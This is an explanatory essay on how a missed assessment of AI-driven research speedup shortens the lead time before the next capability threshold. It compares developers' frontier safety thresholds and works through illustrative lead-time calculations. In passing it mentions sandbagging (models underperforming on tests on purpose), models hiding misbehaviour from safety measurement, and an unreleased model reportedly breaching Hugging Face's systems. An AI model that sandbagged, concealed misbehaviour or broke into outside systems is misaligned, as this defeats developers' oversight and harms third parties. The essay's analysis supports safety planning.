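# How a missed AI research automation capability shortens the time to the next capability threshold

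## AI research uplift, capability thresholds and assessment intervals

Companies that develop advanced AI models use them to write code, set up experiments and help interpret results when developing the next ones. AI research uplift is the increase in research output from this help. It matters for safety mainly because of timing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each named capability levels that require stronger safeguards, and each periodically checks its models against those levels. If a check misses a model's ability to speed up AI research while the company's staff are already using that model, the company will keep planning for the old pace of progress even though its models are improving faster, and the next level may arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

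### From faster tasks to faster progress

AI research and development starts with ideas, such as a change to a network's design or a new way of rewarding a model for good answers. Engineers turn these ideas into code and test them in small experiments, where many fail. The ideas that work go into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a large model's parameters over weeks or months. Researchers then test the trained model and use what they learn to develop new ideas.

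AI help reaches these stages unevenly. A model that writes code quickly does little to speed up a training run delayed by a lack of available chips. A task speedup, meaning how much faster a person or team completes given tasks with AI, can therefore be far larger than the speedup of the whole project. Suppose half of a 100-day project is coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, those 50 days shrink to 5 and the project takes 55 days, making it about 1.8 times faster. Even with instant coding, the project would still take 50 days, so faster coding alone can at most double the pace, a limit known as Amdahl's law. This calculation somewhat understates the effect of AI because it assumes a fixed mix of work. When coding takes less time, a team will write more code and run experiments that nobody would have bothered to code before.

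The progress multiplier, *m*, is the rate of capability progress with AI help divided by the rate without it. It depends on everything that goes into a better model, above all computing power, so speeding up a project does not necessarily speed up progress by the same amount. A footnote in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now in force gives an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times more efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would mean fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input need not yield twice the progress.

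The same figures illustrate the size of the gap. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement and the supply of chips grows as before, algorithms improve ninefold in a year and computing power grows threefold, for a combined 27-fold gain. That is three factors of three instead of the ordinary year's two, so *m* is 1.5. Algorithms would have to improve at three times their old pace to raise *m* to 2 with the same growth in chips.

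Statements about how much work AI does are hard to convert into the multiplier *m*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. That could mean a large multiplier or a rather modest one, depending on which work the agents do and what was holding the research back.

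### The thresholds now in force

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. These thresholds are the core of what METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, calls frontier safety policies. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

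Most thresholds concern a direct harm, such as help with making a biological weapon. The AI research threshold exists because Anthropic reasons that faster AI research alone could very quickly bring on every other threat in its policy.

The current wordings come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Some describe a task ability, meaning work a model can do or help with, while others describe a rate of progress. The security levels in the last column refer to a scale by the research institute RAND for how well a developer protects a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft.

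| Developer and threshold | Stated as | Wording, in short | What crossing calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D, first test | Task ability | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Comprehensive logging and AI analysis of critical development work, ambitious security projects, alignment assessments, externally reviewed risk reports |
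| Anthropic, automated R&D, second test | Rate | AI capabilities advance at double the baseline rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, and the trend points to further acceleration | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Task ability | Impact equal to giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
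| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator | Task ability | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator | Rate | A generation's worth of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Rate | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Security level 3, plus a safety case for external and high-risk internal deployment |
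| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Task ability | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Security level 4, recommended for the whole field, plus the same safety case |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a deployment is acceptably safe.

A company can test whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by an ability before the model goes into wide use, but it can confirm a threshold defined by a rate of progress only after some of that progress has happened. This is why OpenAI labels one half of its Critical level "leading" and the other "lagging". The lagging half requires a fivefold pace that lasts for several months, and three months at that pace produce as much progress as fifteen months at the 2024 rate. Google DeepMind's acceleration level also depends on progress that has already happened.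 Anthropic counts a doubling that it observes "or expects", so it can in principle act on a forecast.

Anthropic's rate test also differs from *m* = 2, although the two look similar. The company compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic's July revision clarified that the threshold has not been crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Suppose good ideas have become harder to find, so that unaided progress would have dropped to half its old pace, and AI restores that pace. Then *m* is 2, but Anthropic's second test is not met. Anthropic reasons that the trend may well continue as it is in such a case, and it wants the threshold to mark the onset of runaway self-improvement.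 That aim is defensible, but it means AI can provide a large uplift without crossing the threshold.

Google DeepMind puts no number on "substantially". OpenAI sets its threshold at a fivefold pace and Anthropic at a twofold one, so a company whose models improved at three times the old rate could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, objects that OpenAI never says what would make a research scientist "superhuman". This matters because the superhuman research scientist is the leading indicator, the part of the Critical level that could give early warning. The critique also points out that in the documentation for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, self-improvement was the only tracked risk that no outside body had evaluated.

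OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still assessed AI self-improvement against the High level. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High and the release's other model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below High.

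Companies also differ in how firmly they commit to act when a model crosses the threshold. OpenAI's halt is the strictest response on paper. Google DeepMind may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if it judges the lower level adequate. Anthropic separates its own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to alone. But it promises to delay development as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model past this threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

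### Misses, and why assessments come at intervals

A miss is a false negative, in which a model has crossed a threshold but the developer's assessment places it below. The most common worry is that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools and prompts continue to be found. It also studies sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. For AI research, developers have evidence that they lack for biological weapons, because they are the heaviest users of the capability. Google DeepMind does not expect any outside group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may draw on its own experience of how much AI speeds up its research.

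In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy updates that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the AI research threshold then in force, but that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

A developer cannot run full assessments continuously, because each one requires specialists, time to get the best performance out of the model, and a review of the evidence, often while the model is still changing. Anthropic at first allowed three months between assessments, then extended this to six in 2024 because the shorter interval had led its teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. The assessment interval, *T*, is the calendar time between two full assessments. During this time, the developer relies on the last result plus a margin. Google DeepMind makes this margin explicit with "alert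 thresholds" below the real ones, set so that a model reaches the alert threshold before it can reach the real one unexamined.

A safety margin is measured in capability, but the interval between assessments is measured in time, so choosing a margin that covers the interval requires assuming a rate of progress. If a model doubles that rate and nobody notices, a margin meant to last six months lasts three. Google DeepMind may test more often or move its alert thresholds when progress speeds up, but it has to detect the speedup first.

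### Lead time

Lead time is the calendar time between recognising one threshold and reaching the next. Developers need it because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI gives this as the purpose of its High level for self-improvement. It expects the Critical level to demand large investments in safety research, operations and security, and wants to be well into them by the time it reaches High.

The response time, *R*, is the time needed to put the required safeguards in place after a developer recognises that a threshold has been crossed. In a cybersecurity case in the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model then unreleased, might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it validated its safeguards, and that many of Astra's research workloads were waiting for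 a move to more secure systems. The response time was therefore longer than eleven days, even though part of the work had begun earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), that work began after another unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also made time for the work by slowing down, but a developer that does not know it has crossed a threshold has no such reason to slow down.

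The detection delay, *D*, is the calendar time between crossing a threshold and recognizing it. The threshold gap, *G*, is the distance from one threshold to the next, measured here in baseline months. A baseline month is the amount of progress a company made in one month before the uplift. None of the three companies gives a figure for *G*, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

A company runs a full assessment every three months (*T* = 3). On 1 January its newest model crosses the AI research threshold and doubles the rate of progress (*m* = 2). The next threshold lies twelve baseline months away (*G* = 12), and the safeguards for it take four months to build (*R* = 4). The company reaches that next threshold on 1 July, six months earlier than it would have at the old rate.

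If the January assessment detects the crossing, the company has six months of lead time and finishes the safeguards on 1 May, two months before it reaches the next threshold. If the January assessment misses the crossing and the April one detects it, *D* is three months. In those three months the company makes six baseline months of progress, three more than its schedule allowed for, and those three are the excess progress. The remaining six baseline months take three calendar months at the doubled rate, so the safeguards, which are ready on 1 August, are a month too late. Without the uplift, the same delay would have left nine months of lead time, more than twice what the safeguards required. If the April assessment also misses the crossing, the company discovers it on 1 July, the day it reaches the next threshold, and has no lead time.

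## The argument, premise by premise

The company in the example above ran out of time because several things were true at once. Written out as an argument, they are:

1. A company uses a model that gives it real research uplift, and none of its assessments has recorded that uplift.
2. Because of this model, the company's capabilities advance faster than they used to.
3. The next capability threshold lies on the same path of progress, so the company reaches it sooner.
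4. The company chose its assessment interval by looking at past rates of progress.
5. Nobody recognises the uplift before the next assessment.

Therefore, when recognition comes, the company has less lead time than it planned for, and possibly none.

Faster progress and late recognition are enough to shorten the lead time. The premise about the interval explains why the company is unprepared. If it had planned for a doubled pace, it would have the same few months left but would have expected them. Only two claims in the argument are true by definition: a miss leaves a crossing unrecorded, and a model that has passed a threshold defined by an observed rate of progress has come with faster progress. The rest are factual claims that may not hold at every company.

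### Davidson's danger and warning levels

Most parts of this argument had been published by March 2025. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note for the research group Forethought, described AI speeding up AI progress just when labs should be most cautious. Dangerous capabilities could then arrive faster than anyone can manage them, a lab could gain power faster than regulators can react, and its rivals could feel forced to rush.

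Davidson considers a model dangerous if it could triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. Software progress means better algorithms, data and ways of using a model, without any extra chips. If the computing power a lab needs to train a model of a given ability used to halve every twelve months, it would now halve every four. That is an eightfold efficiency gain over a year, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the same hardware.

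The warning comes earlier, when the pace of software progress has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. Davidson argues that a lab should pause at that point unless it already has strong protections, such as security that can keep out state attackers. The time between a doubled and a tripled pace is meant to be the lab's lead time. Because a sudden acceleration could shrink that time to weeks, Davidson added AI that can do many research tasks on its own as another warning sign, which does not depend on tracking the pace.

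The doubled-pace warning requires three years' worth of progress in 18 months. The window is long so that a lucky streak won't trigger the warning. A lab could therefore progress at double speed for a year and a half before the warning appeared, although Davidson accepts six months if AI is very likely the cause.

Davidson's levels also cover only software progress, while Anthropic's rate test counts all progress, including progress from more chips. In Anthropic's own example, overall progress doubles only once algorithms improve three times as fast. By those figures, Anthropic's threshold is about the same as Davidson's danger level, and Davidson's warning level corresponds to an overall multiplier of only about 1.5.

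### Use before assessment, and what use does to the pace

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them to the public. An assessment timed to the public release would come after that use had begun.

A company could make the first premise false by assessing each new model before using it for research. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help improve the next one, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait helps if the company uses it to run an assessment that finds the uplift, but if the assessment misses the uplift, the wait only delays the problem by two weeks.

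Whether using the model speeds up progress depends partly on which threshold it has crossed. For thresholds defined by a task ability, such as OpenAI's High level, this is an open question each time. Even an impressive research assistant can produce a fairly small multiplier, as a rough calculation based on Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, illustrates. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms. Doubling the labour then speeds up algorithmic progress by the square root of two, or about 1.4. If algorithms account for half of overall progress and the supply of chips grows as before, the multiplier *m* is about 1.2. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would take a four- to ninefold uplift to labour.

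Anthropic can declare even a rate-based threshold met before progress has doubled, because it also counts a doubling that it expects. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company declared its threshold met in November based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models.

The argument also requires progress to be faster than the rate assumed in the schedule. If AI only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, the next threshold arrives on the expected date.

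A faster pace brings the next threshold closer whatever its cause, but the cause affects how long the pace can last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists other explanations for the strong benchmark results of Anthropic's Mythos model, including a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute. A fluke would mean that there was no acceleration. A jump in compute would also bring the next threshold closer, though Todd points out that the company couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate. AI uplift is more worrying because it can persist, and even grow, without a matching increase in spending on chips.

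### When the next threshold has to wait for chips

The third premise, that the next threshold lies on the same path of progress, is the easiest to challenge. Suppose a company cannot reach the next threshold until a new generation of chips arrives in twelve months. Even if AI helps the company finish all its research in six months, it must wait another six for the hardware. The company then reaches the threshold on the planned date, so the missed uplift does not reduce the lead time. Davidson listed such waits among the natural delays that currently temper the race between labs.

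But there may be more than one way to reach a capability threshold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. Suppose the next threshold takes eight times the company's current effective computing power, meaning hardware multiplied by efficiency, and that the new chips would supply all of it. Software alone would need three doublings, which take thirteen and a half months at the old pace, so the company would reach the threshold sooner with the new chips. If AI doubles the pace of software progress, three doublings take less than seven months, and the company crosses the threshold on its old chips more than five months early.

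This substitution has limits. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that some software improvements, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models, bring large gains only at high training compute. A company with a fixed stock of chips might therefore run out of efficiency gains well before the third doubling. In fields such as biology, progress may have to wait for slow and costly feedback from the real world.

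Training runs are an intermediate case, since they can take three months or more. If a twelve-month gap includes a three-month run that nobody can shorten, doubling the pace of everything else cuts the gap to seven and a half months instead of six. The premise is therefore often partly true, and the company loses some lead time, but less than a simple calculation would suggest.

### The interval and the moment of recognition

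Companies usually set their assessment intervals in months. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under the current version of its policy. Davidson suggested that labs may need to rerun their evaluations more often if progress speeds up. The fourth premise would be false for a company that shortened its interval in this way. A company could do so without knowing why it was moving faster, as long as it measured its pace.

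Recognition can also come after the interval ends, because an assessment takes time. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, one commenter noted that under the wording of the six-month rule, the full tests might not have started by six months.

The most serious objection to the argument as a whole is that the people doing the research would notice AI speeding it up. Davidson expected AI's role in any such speedup to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab". In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) likewise thought that increasing automation was unlikely to catch developers off guard. If they are right, the detection delay inside a company is close to zero whatever the interval, and the argument mostly concerns outsiders.

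They are probably right about automation, since engineers almost certainly notice when they stop writing their own code. It is harder for an individual engineer to tell how fast the company's models are improving and whether AI is the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data, but METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. People who can see that AI is helping a great deal may still disagree for months about whether it has crossed a threshold.

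### Whether preparation speeds up as well

Losing lead time does harm only if the company or the government can no longer finish its safeguards in time. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started with a comfortable margin.

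AI could also speed up that work, shortening the response time along with the lead time. Chan, Winter and colleagues think this may happen in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

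Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect safety research to lag in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI. They observe that progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, especially if models hide their misbehaviour, and that safety research may therefore be harder to accelerate. They also doubt that institutions will speed up. Institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and faster AI research could bring destructive capabilities sooner without speeding up that response.

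Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. If that still holds, and the next threshold is less than two years away even at the pace before the uplift, a company that starts preparing only when it recognises a crossing would already be too late to have most of those practices ready. The uplift would leave it even less time.

### A constant speedup is enough

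A weak version of the argument about lead time requires only a constant multiplier above 1 on the pace of AI progress. People often discuss AI research automation together with an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress happen within months, but this version does not require one.

Suppose AI speeds up AI progress by 25%, which few people would call an explosion, and the speedup never grows. The next threshold is twelve months away at the old pace, and the company recognises the speedup after three months. Because it now reaches the threshold after 9.6 months, it has 6.6 months left instead of nine, a loss of more than a quarter of its lead time.

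Even a temporary multiplier shortens the time to the threshold. If the pace doubles for three months and then returns to normal, perhaps because the easy ideas have run out, the company keeps the extra progress and reaches the threshold after nine months instead of twelve.

In the strong version, the multiplier grows. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the idea to future systems that could handle the entire development cycle, and notes that sceptics usually point to the time it takes to build better chips. If the loop takes hold, a company that adjusts its assessment interval to the new pace may find the interval out of date again at the next assessment.

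The two versions require very different evidence. Chan, Winter and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level that would trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The objection that chips or diminishing returns will stop the loop is a reason to reject the strong version but not the weak one. A constant multiplier is also a somewhat stronger assumption than it appears. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to provide more and more help just to hold progress at its new pace. For the weak version, AI has to do this only until the next threshold.

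A missed capability that doesn't speed up research leaves the date of the next threshold unchanged. Suppose an assessment overlooks a model's ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the company finds out three months later. The harm in that time could be far worse than any caused by research uplift. But the company's models keep improving at the old rate, so it loses only the three months of delay. A missed research uplift also brings forward every threshold that research can reach, including the one for biological weapons.

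### Unmeasured, misread or undisclosed

An assessment can miss an uplift because nobody measured it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues found that existing benchmarks focus on software engineering and largely leave out other parts of research, such as generating ideas and deciding which to pursue. They cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would perform better, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A model with this ability could save a company months of failed experiments without scoring any higher on a coding test.

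A company can also measure the uplift and misread the result. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR judged that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative answer. Most important for this argument, Anthropic's case overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. These flaws don't prove that Anthropic missed a threshold crossing in February. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based that judgment on evidence that appeared after the model's release.

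Finally, people inside a company may know of or strongly suspect an uplift without telling anyone outside. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of two in its public risk report in August. In a confidential version, the company gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above two was plausible. The two versions are consistent, but a government deciding how soon to prepare would have wanted to know that the speedup could plausibly exceed two.

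In such a case, the company can start on its safeguards at once, while the detection delay continues for governments and competitors. Outsiders also can't easily work out the pace for themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could explain the data as a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but that this explanation fails once the company's internal models are included. Anthropic does have a safety reason for withholding some of this information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers.

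## How much lead time is lost at a constant uplift

For the same uplift and detection delay, the number of months of lead time lost to a miss depends on whether the comparison is with the company's old schedule, a company that recognises the crossing at once and carries on, or a company that recognises it at once and slows down. The model used here to calculate these losses is a simple illustration, not a published result.

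From the day its model crosses the AI research threshold, a company progresses *m* times as fast as before, so in *t* calendar months it makes *mt* baseline months of progress. The next threshold is *G* baseline months away, so the company reaches it after *G*/*m* calendar months. The company recognises the first crossing *D* calendar months after it happens. These calculations assume that the multiplier rises to *m* immediately and stays constant, although a real one would probably grow or fade. They also assume that progress without AI would have continued at its old rate and that a chip shortage doesn't slow the company.

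The examples use a gap of twelve baseline months and a detection delay of three calendar months. The gap is a guess. The delay is more realistic, because three months is the shortest interval at which Anthropic plans to publish risk reports, and the company may have had a real delay of about that length. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's acceleration threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, nearly four months later. However, Zinner also reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by July.

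### Against the old schedule

The company planned for *G* months and gets *G*/*m*, so it loses *G*(1 − 1/*m*) months of lead time. If the pace has doubled and the planned gap was twelve months, it loses six months.

This formula does not include the detection delay. A company that recognised the crossing on the first day would still have six months less lead time than its old schedule assumed, though it would know early enough to draw up a new one. The shortfall therefore measures how wrong the schedule was, and the assessment is not to blame for all of it.

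The shortfall can never exceed *G*, since even infinitely fast progress could only bring the next threshold forward to the day of the crossing. Modest multipliers already cause much of the loss. A 25% speedup removes 2.4 months of lead time and a doubling removes six, while going from a doubled pace to a quadrupled one removes only three more. Those three months still matter a great deal, because they are half of the lead time the company had left at the doubled pace.

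### If the company carries on at the new pace

If two companies cross the threshold on the same day, with the same multiplier, and never slow down, the one that recognises the crossing immediately has *G*/*m* months of lead time. The other recognises it *D* months later and has *G*/*m* − *D* months, so it loses *D* months of lead time whatever the multiplier.

But faster progress also shortens the available lead. The share lost is *D* divided by *G*/*m*, or *mD*/*G*. Without any uplift, a three-month delay uses up a quarter of a twelve-month lead. At a doubled pace it uses up half of a six-month lead, and at a quadrupled pace it uses up all of a three-month lead. If the delay is longer than the lead, the company passes the next threshold before it has recognised the first, and the loss is capped at the full lead.

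### If detection brings back the old pace

A company might instead respond to a crossing by returning to its old rate of progress, for example by keeping the new model out of its research. If it does this on the first day, it has the full *G* months of lead time. If it recognises the crossing only after *D* months, it has already covered *mD* baseline months. The remaining *G* − *mD* take one calendar month each at the old rate, so missing the crossing shortens its lead time by *mD* months.

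At a doubled pace, the company loses six of its twelve months of lead time, twice the length of the delay. In the earlier example, it crossed the threshold on 1 January and recognised this on 1 April. If it had returned to its old pace in January, it would have reached the next threshold twelve months later. Because it slows down only in April, it reaches that threshold on 1 October, three months sooner. Those three months are the excess progress, (*m* − 1)*D*. The other three lost months are January to March, when the company did not prepare.

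The slowdown still helps. The safeguards in that example take four months to build, so the company has them ready on 1 August, two months before it needs them. If it had kept up the doubled pace, they would have been a month late.

The table gives the results for four multipliers, with *G* = 12 and *D* = 3.

| Multiplier *m* | Shortfall against the old schedule | Share of lead lost if the pace continues | Lead left if the pace continues | Lead left if the old pace returns |
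|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 months | 37.5% | 5 months | 7.5 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 50% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 75% | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 100% | 0 months | 0 months |

The share lost would be the same if the old pace returned, because *mD* out of *G* is also *mD*/*G*. The company covers that share of the distance to the next threshold during the delay. Afterwards, it can change only how many calendar months the rest of the distance takes.

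A single formula covers both responses and partial slowdowns. If the company moves at *p* times its old rate after recognising the crossing, it has (*G* − *mD*)/*p* months left, and the miss has shortened its lead time by *mD*/*p*. The loss is *D* if the company keeps its faster pace (*p* = *m*) and *mD* if it returns to its old rate (*p* = 1). With *G* at 12 months and *D* at 3, a company that slows from three times its old rate to one and a half times has two months left, instead of the eight it would have had if it had recognised the crossing immediately.

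Under the formula, the more a company slows down on recognising a crossing, the more months it loses to a miss, because it would have had more months without the miss. It still ends up with more time than a company that carries on. At a doubled pace, the company that slows down loses six months and has six left, while the one that carries on loses three and has three left.

### Which multipliers are realistic

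In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Mowshowitz gives a similar range, from about 1.3 to 3. These figures compare the new pace with the old one, so they can include the effects of causes other than AI, but a schedule depends on the total pace.

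If the company continues at the new pace after a three-month delay, it has almost eight months left before the next capability threshold at a multiplier of 1.1, but little more than one month at 2.9.

With a multiplier of 3, each year would bring as much improvement as the three years from just before ChatGPT to GPT-5. This comparison comes from METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study that asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely such a speedup was. A three-month delay would then hide nine months of progress at the earlier pace.

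The last row of the table is the least plausible for now. Under the rough assumptions from Cotra used earlier, a multiplier of 4 would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast, and for that researchers' labour would have to become about 49 times as productive, compared with nine times for a multiplier of 2. Anyone who reads the rows as task speedups will therefore greatly overestimate the loss. A multiplier of 4 might also be hard to overlook for three months.

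### How long a delay the company can afford

If the company carries on at the new pace, it finishes its safeguards in time only if the lead left after the delay is at least as long as the response time *R*. The longest delay it can afford is therefore *G*/*m* − *R*. If it returns to the old pace on recognising the crossing, the longest delay is (*G* − *R*)/*m*. For a gap of twelve baseline months and a response time of three months, this gives:

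| Multiplier *m* | Longest delay if the pace continues | Longest delay if the old pace returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no uplift) | 9 months | 9 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 1 month | 3 months |
| 4 | 0 months | 2.25 months |

The time a company has to notice a crossing shrinks quickly as its pace increases. If it would have had nine months at its old pace, it has three months at double that pace and one month at triple. At quadruple the pace, it has to recognise the crossing on the day it happens. At any faster pace, even immediate recognition is too late unless the company also slows down or builds its safeguards faster.

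Davidson recommended that labs measure their software progress every two months. Even if one measurement were enough to reveal an uplift, a two-month delay would be short enough if the pace of progress doubled, but twice as long as the company could allow if it tripled.

These figures depend heavily on the gap to the next threshold, which nobody knows. If the threshold is six baseline months away, a company at a doubled pace has three months and needs all of them for its safeguards. If the threshold is 24 baseline months away, the same company has 12 months, so it can be delayed by nine and still have its safeguards ready in time.

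A company can work to reduce its response time. At a doubled pace, building the safeguards a month faster adds a whole month to the tolerable delay, while finding out that the gap is a month longer than expected adds only half a month. Preparing some safeguards before any assessment shows a crossing is therefore a good way to protect against a miss.

### Whether the miss itself speeds anything up

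A sceptic could reply that a miss does not accelerate anything, because researchers would use the model and get the same speedup even if the company's risk report had classified it correctly.

The sceptic is right if the company would have carried on at the new pace anyway, because the next threshold then arrives after *G*/*m* months with or without the miss. The miss still leaves the company less time to prepare, which may be a serious loss.

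A missed capability reduces lead time if detecting it would have led the company to return to its old pace. At a doubled pace, a three-month miss brings the next threshold forward from month twelve to month nine, and each further month before detection brings it forward by another month. The model causes the acceleration, but the company would have stopped it had it known.

A pause of fixed length does not count as a return to the old pace. If a company stops work for one month whenever it recognises a crossing, then resumes at full speed, it will reach the next threshold one month later than it otherwise would. The delay is the same whether it recognises the crossing in January or in April, provided it does so before reaching the next threshold. Either way, the pause adds a month of lead time, so the miss still reduces lead time by exactly *D*.

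The strength of the argument depends on what a company would have done with a correct assessment. Under current policies, it would mostly have carried on. Anthropic's plan for its AI research threshold does not include slowing down, except for a promised delay when no competitor is close behind. In April, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even where the policy does not require it. When the company declared the threshold met in November, it was still "evaluating the implications", according to Zinner.

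Anthropic's first policy was stricter. As GovAI describes it, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under that rule, the company in the earlier example would have stopped on 1 July and waited a month for its safeguards. The miss would have delayed its progress by a month, but nobody would have faced a more capable model without the safeguards. The rule works only if the company recognises the first crossing before it reaches the next level, since otherwise it does not know to stop.

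OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical level has the same weakness. A halt preserves whatever lead time is left, but at five times the old pace, twelve baseline months are used up in 2.4 calendar months. Part of the delay is built into the lagging indicator, which requires several months at that pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes "several" to mean six and assumes that the pace jumps straight to fivefold and stays there. On that reading, roughly three years of progress (30 baseline months, to be exact) accumulate before the halt. That is far more than the twelve in the example, and the company would not have missed anything by its own rules.

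Some evidence suggests that recognising a threshold can change the pace, though it comes from cybersecurity. OpenAI's slowdown over its Astra model in August included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the training stage that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models it meant to deploy. In the constant-uplift model, a two-week pause adds half a month of lead time no matter when the threshold is recognised.

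Some of OpenAI's other measures are more lasting. It estimated that its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run. If such measures slow research permanently, recognizing the threshold late gives the company more time at the faster pace and brings the next threshold somewhat closer. But OpenAI was also responding to the breach of Hugging Face, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed it down.

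Davidson's proposal comes closest to a lasting slowdown. Besides the pause at a doubled pace of software progress, it includes a speed limit: a lab works out how fast it can safely advance and commits not to go faster. If a missed uplift pushed a lab over the limit, the miss would actually speed up progress, because the lab would have slowed down had it known. Davidson allows an exception for a lab that would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

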